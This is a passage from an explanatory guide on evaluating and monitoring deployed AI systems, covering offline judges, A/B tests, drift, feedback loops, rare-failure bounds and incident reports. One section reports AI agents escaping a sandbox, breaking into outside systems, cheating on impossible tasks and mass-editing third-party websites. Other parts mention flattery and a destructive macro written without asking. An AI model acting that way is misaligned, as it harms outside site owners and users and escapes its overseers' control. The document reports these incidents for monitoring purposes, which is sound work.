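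The most promising benchmark used an LLM judge to estimate whether a programmer would accept or reject each suggestion. Candidates with a higher ratio of estimated acceptances to rejections tended to have fewer dismissals in live use, with rank correlations of −0.71 in the first phase and −0.45 in the second. Each phase had only about ten experiments, and the interval for the second correlation runs from −0.92 to 0.34.

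Other teams report stronger correlations. *A/B Agent* (2026) presents a system that proposes changes for companies to test. A separate language model scored the proposals, and its overall scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the live results, while its scores for correctness reached 0.74. Nubank's simulator also reached 0.74, but with only four versions. A team can't assume its own evaluation resembles any of these, so it has to compare its offline results with the live results of its own past launches.

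### Predicting the effect of a change

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) argues that an evaluation can replace a live experiment only if the effects it measures predict live effects across comparable changes. Teams usually validate an LLM judge by checking that it agrees with people about individual answers, which the paper argues is the wrong check for a release decision.

The idea comes from medicine, where a blood marker may track survival across patients and still fail to predict which treatments prolong life. The same could happen at the insurer, even if people agree with a judge's scores for the clarity of refusal letters. One change might make the letters clearer by removing jargon, and fewer customers would phone for help. Another might make them clearer by stating the refusal more bluntly, and more customers would phone to complain. The scores would be accurate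 for both sets of letters but wouldn't predict whether calls rise or fall.

To find out whether an evaluation does predict live effects, a team can collect its past changes and compare the two effects of each one. Both are noisy, which makes the relation look weaker than it is. If *R*² is the true squared correlation, the team will observe about

R²<sub>observed</sub> = R² · [ V<sub>eval</sub> / (V<sub>eval</sub> + N<sub>eval</sub>) ] · [ V<sub>live</sub> / (V<sub>live</sub> + N<sub>live</sub>) ]

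where V is the variance of the true effects between changes and N is the variance due to measurement noise. Schultzberg's example is an assistant that answers customers' questions. The true effects on its evaluation score have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the team measures each with a standard error of 1 point. The true effects on the share of problems it resolves have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the A/B tests have a standard error of 0.3 as well. A true value of 0.6 then appears as

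0.6 × 4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.24

The team can correct for this by subtracting the known noise from each variance. The correction makes little difference to Booking.com's result. The correlation of −0.1 has a square of 0.01, which would rise to only 0.025 after correction if there were as much noise as in this example.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If a team scores the same conversations that it uses for the A/B test, a chance run of easy customers raises both results. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, this made a true value of 0.6 look like 0.98. Many launch records, including the Copilot record, also contain only changes that had already passed an offline check. This filtering can make the corrected value far too high, even 1.

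### Ship, test or kill

With enough past changes, the team can estimate the chance that a new one will fail to help users, given its effect *x* on the evaluation. Schultzberg's rule has three outcomes:

- Ship the change if the chance that its live effect is zero or negative is at most α.
- Kill it if the chance that its live effect is positive is at most α.
- Otherwise, run an A/B test.

In the example, the average change raises the evaluation score by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the expected live effect of a new change is about 0.05 + 0.093 · (x − 0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.22. Here are the decisions for α = 10%:

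| Effect on the evaluation (points) | Expected live effect (points) | Chance of no benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.37 | 96% | Kill |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | Test |
| +2 | 0.19 | 19% | Test |
| +4 | 0.38 | 4% | Ship |

The exact limits are +2.94 and −3.02. Without an experiment, the team can ship about 14% of its changes and reject about 6%, so four in five still need an A/B test. Even if the squared correlation were 0.9, more than half of the changes would still need one.

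The rule also needs many comparable past changes. The example has 200, but Booking.com reported 23 comparisons and Copilot 20. Schultzberg simulated teams that aimed to keep harmful changes below 5% of those they shipped. With 100 past changes, one team in five missed this target, and with 400, about one in 17 did.

Combining different kinds of change to get a larger sample can make the problem worse. In another simulation, the squared correlation was 0.72 for one kind of change, such as rewording a prompt, and 0.02 for another, such as replacing the model. Combining them gave 0.27, which is inaccurate for both. When the team applied the rule from the combined data to the second kind, 10.6% of the changes it shipped were harmful, about twice the limit it had set.

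### A slightly biased judge

An LLM judge adds a kind of error that the correction for noise can't remove. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions, the measured effect merely shrinks. But suppose it is slightly less likely to recognise good answers from the candidate, perhaps because they are in an unfamiliar style:

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really good | 63% | 65% |
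| Good answers that the judge passes | 90% | 87% |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 5% | 5% |
| All answers that the judge passes | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The last figure for the candidate is 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35%. A real gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more answers would only make the team more confident in the wrong result.

To find such a bias, people have to label answers from both versions so the team can compare the judge's mistakes on each. This takes a lot of work, because measuring a three-point difference like the one above to within two points requires about 2,000 good answers from each version.

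### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on public records from Upworthy, a website that had tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. The analysis covered 183 headline changes, after excluding tests with too few readers and tests from a period when the site's randomisation had failed. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The live result was the share of readers who clicked.

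The squared correlation, corrected for measurement noise, was 0.023. Noise doesn't explain the low value, because it would have lowered the uncorrected figure only to about 68% of the true one. The rule would have shipped a headline without a test only if the headline's rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so it sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

This is how the rule should behave when an evaluation has no predictive value. The judge rated how informative the headlines were, so the result doesn't show that language models can't predict clicks. A headline that withholds the point may attract more clicks because it is less informative.

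### Why some experiments have to continue

When a team ships changes on offline evidence alone, it no longer learns how those changes affect users. If it runs A/B tests only on changes with smaller offline gains, those tests may look normal even after the evaluation stops predicting the live effects of changes with large gains. The evaluation could easily fail this way if developers learn to write changes that raise the judge's scores without helping users.

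Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, changes that raised the true evaluation score by more than 2 points brought users less and less benefit. The team kept shipping about 19 changes per period without a test, and about six of them were harmful, three times the rate it had promised. A monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations.

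The remedy is to run A/B tests on some of the changes that the rule would ship without a test. The team has to choose these *audits* at random, since the changes it already doubts would not represent the rest. When the simulated team audited 40% of the changes it shipped, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically within three or four periods.

Auditing at that rate requires many of the experiments that offline results would otherwise replace. In the customer-service example, the team would avoid an experiment for only about one change in seven. The audited changes can still go live immediately, because the team only has to keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison.

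## What can be learned after release?

An A/B test usually ends within weeks, but a released model may run for years while its users, inputs and surrounding software change. Developers monitor it throughout that time to catch new faults and to find out how often the system fails in ways too rare for any earlier test to measure.

### What monitors measure

The insurer could set up six kinds of monitoring:

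| What it tracks | Example | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service faults | Crashes, slow replies | Seconds | Wrong decisions delivered on time |
| Input drift | More hospital claims than usual | Hours or days | Changes in what the right decision is |
| Output drift | Approvals rise from 70% to 78% | Hours or days | Errors that cancel out |
| Delayed labels | Appeals that overturn a refusal | Weeks or months | Decisions that nobody contests |
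| User reports | Complaints by phone | Days | Faults that customers don't notice or mention |
| Sampled review | Clerks recheck 200 random decisions a week | Days | Rare faults |

The fastest monitors don't measure whether decisions are right. If the model starts approving 100 more bad claims a week and referring 100 more good ones, its approval rate stays the same. Sampled review measures correctness, but on few claims. If clerks find 5% of 200 decisions wrong, the margin of error is about 3 points, so a rise to 7% could go unnoticed for weeks.

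### A drift score worked by hand

Google's data validation system measures drift by the largest change in any one value's share. Banks and insurers often use the *population stability index* (PSI) instead, which adds up the changes in all the shares:

PSI = Σ<sub>i</sub> (q<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>) · ln(q<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>i</sub>)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of value *i* in the reference data and q<sub>i</sub> its share in the new data. Suppose the insurer compares this month's claims with last year's:

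| Type of claim | Last year (p) | This month (q) | q − p | ln(q/p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Hospital | 30% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| Optical | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.051. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is minor and one above 0.25 is large, so this month's claims would not trigger an alert. The logarithm gives extra weight to values that used to be rare. A rise from 1% to 5% would add 0.064, which is more than this month's total.

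The PSI doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. Suppose the model is right on 97% of dental claims, 92% of hospital claims and 98% of optical claims. This month's drift lowers its overall accuracy from 95.7% to 95.2%. If dental claims had instead risen to 60% of the total and hospital claims had fallen to 20%, the PSI would have been slightly higher, at 0.059, but accuracy would have risen to 96.2%.

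Accuracy can also fall when the inputs don't drift. Suppose the insurer stops covering cosmetic dental work, which makes up 4% of claims and which the model has nearly always approved correctly. At first customers send in the same kinds of claims as before, so the PSI is zero. The model keeps approving the cosmetic work, and its accuracy drops to about 92%. Engineers call this *concept drift*, a change in the right answers for the same inputs.

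A better statistic on the inputs could not solve this, because the claims look the same whether or not the policy has changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about how the data have shifted, estimating a model's accuracy from unlabelled inputs is as hard as finding the best possible model. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels therefore depend on such assumptions. Many assume that the model's confidence is as reliable as it was in testing, but a model not trained on the new policy will approve cosmetic work as confidently as before.

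### Feedback loops

Labels help only if they cover the decisions that might be wrong, and the model's output may determine which decisions get labelled. Suppose the model approves 7,000 of 10,000 claims a month, 140 of them wrongly, and the insurer pays all 7,000 without a clerk's review. Clerks check the 3,000 claims that the model refers, but customers don't appeal when they are paid, so the 140 mistakes are never labelled. If fraudsters discover a kind of false claim that the model accepts, the number of mistakes could double without changing any label that the monitor receives.

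Retraining can make these mistakes permanent. If the developers treat every paid claim as a correct approval, the 140 mistakes become wrong labels in the next training set. Test data from the same records contain the same wrong labels, so a new model that repeats the old mistakes will score better than one that avoids them.

The insurer can break the loop by sending a random 2% of approved claims to clerks, who don't see the model's decision. This adds 140 checks a month. A lender has a harder problem, because it can't learn whether refused applicants would have repaid unless it lends some of them money.

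### Reading users' reactions

Users are often the first to notice a fault, but few report it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for signs of unreported faults in past ChatGPT conversations. A language model reads conversations from users whose settings allow it and picks out those in which the user's mood got worse. It then judges whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and groups similar cases.

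In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether it should remove single cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows without asking or suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing everything. In another, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, which a grader looking at any one reply would not have seen as a problem.

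Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. They are a good place to look, but most violations may still be elsewhere. Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Reviewing only the 5% would find fewer than one in ten violations. Such a review is especially likely to miss flattery of the kind GPT-4o produced in April 2025, because flattery tends to improve people's mood.

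Sheahan built an offline test set to check the judges, using live conversations and testers' deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Experts rated how serious each problem was. On this set, GPT-5 was better than OpenAI's earlier models o3 and o1 at finding real problems and rating their seriousness.

### Three faults in Claude

In August 2025, users began telling Anthropic that Claude's answers had got worse. Three faults overlapped, including the routing and compiler faults that component tests had missed:

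| Fault | Cause | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | August 5 | Fix deployed September 4, complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by September 16 |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on TPU servers sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable | August 25 | September 2 |
| Missing tokens | New code triggered a compiler bug in the routine that finds the likeliest tokens | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

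Anthropic was still rolling out the routing fix on Amazon's cloud service when it published its account. Its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. This was much larger than the share of requests affected, because one person can make many requests. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who made 50 independent requests would have a 33% chance of encountering the fault at least once. In practice, the harm was concentrated on fewer users, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

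Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small canary groups. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which could not separate a working version from a slightly broken one. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints surged on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect them with a routine load-balancing change made that day. Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

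The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on its live systems. But a similar episode followed in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to the software around the model were responsible:

- From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code used a lower reasoning effort by default. Tests had shown slightly worse results in exchange for much shorter waits, but users preferred the better answers.
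- From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- From April 16 to April 20, two new sentences in the standing instructions limited the length of replies. This made Claude worse at coding.

The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that users had left and resumed, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where engineers might have noticed it. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the damage only when they removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

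Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have. OpenAI moved all internal use to its customers' setup when it investigated complaints about its own coding agent, as its *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes. It also added a command for sending feedback and planned extra evaluations across its different combinations of hardware.

These accounts cover faults that enough users noticed and that the companies chose to explain. They are good evidence that a system can pass many tests and still get worse, but they can't show how many smaller faults nobody reported.

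### Agents on other people's websites

A fault can affect people who aren't users, even when it occurs in a test that should have no outside effects. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic then admitted that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. The companies mostly blamed small operational mistakes that gave the agents internet access, and tasks so difficult, or even impossible, that the agents cheated.

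Outside researchers found further activity. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes agents that reportedly made over 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks but chose not to disclose it because it was similar to others it had already shared. Fortune (2026) reports that agents also edited a teacher's chemistry wiki to leave each other links and requested one page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Those requests put one person's access key for a crime database into a log that anyone could read.

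The owners of these sites were harmed but had no access to OpenAI's monitoring. A company can reduce this risk by monitoring what its agents send out as well as their answers, and by telling the site owners as soon as it finds a problem.

### What a record without failures proves

Monitoring can also produce enough trials to put an upper limit on a rare failure rate. Suppose clerks review *n* random approvals and find no mistakes. The usual margin of error formula gives zero when there are no failures, so the insurer needs another method. It can calculate how high the true failure rate *p* could be before finding no mistakes would be very unlikely.

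As with a canary release, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20, so testers call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit. After 140 clean checks the limit is about 2.1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

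Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death:

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't establish safety by test driving alone before they release a car.

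### The record of driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in that calculation. But the 3/n limit applies only to a record without deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a death in September 2025. A motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it was entering a parking lot, landed in front of another car, and died in hospital.

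After one failure, the 95% upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.74/n. For Waymo's mileage that is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human figure of 1.09, and any further deaths would raise it. Deaths are too rare for Waymo's mileage to show whether its cars are more or less dangerous than human drivers. The human figure is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it covers every kind of road in the country. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths.

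The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because they are more common. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. With three observed crashes, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about eight, still far below 58.

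An independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police and found 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers. The rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. The researchers could not calculate rates for other fleets because those companies don't publish their mileage. IIHS considers the current US system for collecting these data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

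Crash rates can leave out some of a system's mistakes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes involving Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious. In one case, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. A driver going around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The company's comparison leaves this crash out because it counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. Police records have the same gap for human drivers, so the comparison is fair, but a team looking for faults needs to read the crash reports as well as count them.

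### What an update does to the evidence

The 3/n limit applies to *n* trials of the same system, but Waymo combines miles from many software releases. The company says that separating the miles by release would leave too few for each comparison. Its fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If it changed the driving software every month and counted each version's miles separately, a month without deaths would show only that the death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human figure.

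Combining the records of several releases makes sense if each release is about as safe as the last. But the combined record is then evidence more about how the company approves releases than about the software now on the road. Waymo uses its record in much this way, deciding through tests before release whether a candidate is ready and treating the crash figures as a check on that process.

A team whose model works on separate items, like the insurer's, can sometimes carry over more. If the candidate gives the same decision as the incumbent on an item, it is wrong only where the incumbent is wrong. So on the same stream of claims,

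p<sub>new</sub> ≤ p<sub>old</sub> + d

where *d* is the share of claims on which the two disagree. If 30,000 reviewed decisions by the incumbent contained no mistakes, its limit is 0.01%. A candidate that disagrees on 0.5% of claims could be wrong on up to 0.51%, and the insurer can lower that figure by reviewing the disagreements. The method doesn't work for a car, because one different decision changes everything the car meets afterwards.

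The size of an update is a poor predictor of its effect. Claude Code's length limit added only two sentences to the instructions and did not change the model.

### Forecasting rare failures

The 3/n limit uses only one fact about each trial, whether it failed. Language models can supply more, because a prompt that got a safe reply once may get a harmful one on another attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of a bad reply to each prompt, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small sample to the riskiest in a much larger one:

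1. They take between 100 and 1,000 prompts and estimate for each the probability *p* of the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by generating many replies or, for one exact sentence, from the probabilities the model gives its tokens.
2. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as *p* rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
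4. Among *n* prompts, they expect the riskiest to be at the point where this share is 1/n. Solving for the score gives ψ<sub>n</sub> = −(ln n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is p<sub>n</sub> = exp(−exp(−ψ<sub>n</sub>)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. It implies that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same fraction. Here is an invented example in which the fraction is two thirds:

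| Number of prompts | −ln p | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

A team that tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong, yet the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is forecast to succeed about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They measured the probability that older Claude models would produce a particular harmful sentence. When the method forecast this probability for the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts, its average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. The new method came within a factor of ten in 72% of forecasts. It underestimated the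 risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these probabilities were tiny, so an error of a factor of 50 is less serious than it sounds. In a smaller and more realistic test, any reply that contained a key ingredient counted as a success. The forecast probability was off by 0.17 on average, and 75% of the time the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

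A product can also fail without any very risky prompt. The chance of at least one bad reply to *n* prompts is

1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

If each of 100,000 prompts has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the total is 63%.

The forecasts cover only more prompts of the same kind. In every test, the small and large samples came from the same source, whereas people who want harmful answers change their approach when one fails. The larger samples were also at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, a small increase compared with the scale of products that receive billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues suggest running the method during live use, when a team could refit the line as real prompts arrive.

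### From an incident to a regression test

The workflow becomes a loop when a fault found in use turns into an offline test. The corrupted output in Claude went through the whole cycle:

1. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic deployed the wrong setting to its TPU servers.
2. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and others got obvious syntax errors in code.
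3. In late August, the growing number of complaints led engineers to open an investigation.
4. On September 2, they identified the fault and reversed the change.
5. They added tests for unexpected characters to the checks that run when they deploy software.

The company doesn't describe the new tests in detail, but the insurer could write a similar one for its letters. Before each release, a program would send a fixed set of English prompts to every type of server and flag any reply containing characters from another script. This needs no labelled answers, and leaving out requests for translation would avoid most false alarms. The number of replies matters more because, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n limit, the test needs about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that corrupts one reply in 1,000.

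Such a test mainly protects against the return of a known fault. It would have missed the Claude Code problems of 2026, because the output was ordinary English. After those problems, Anthropic added a broad set of evaluations, run on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.
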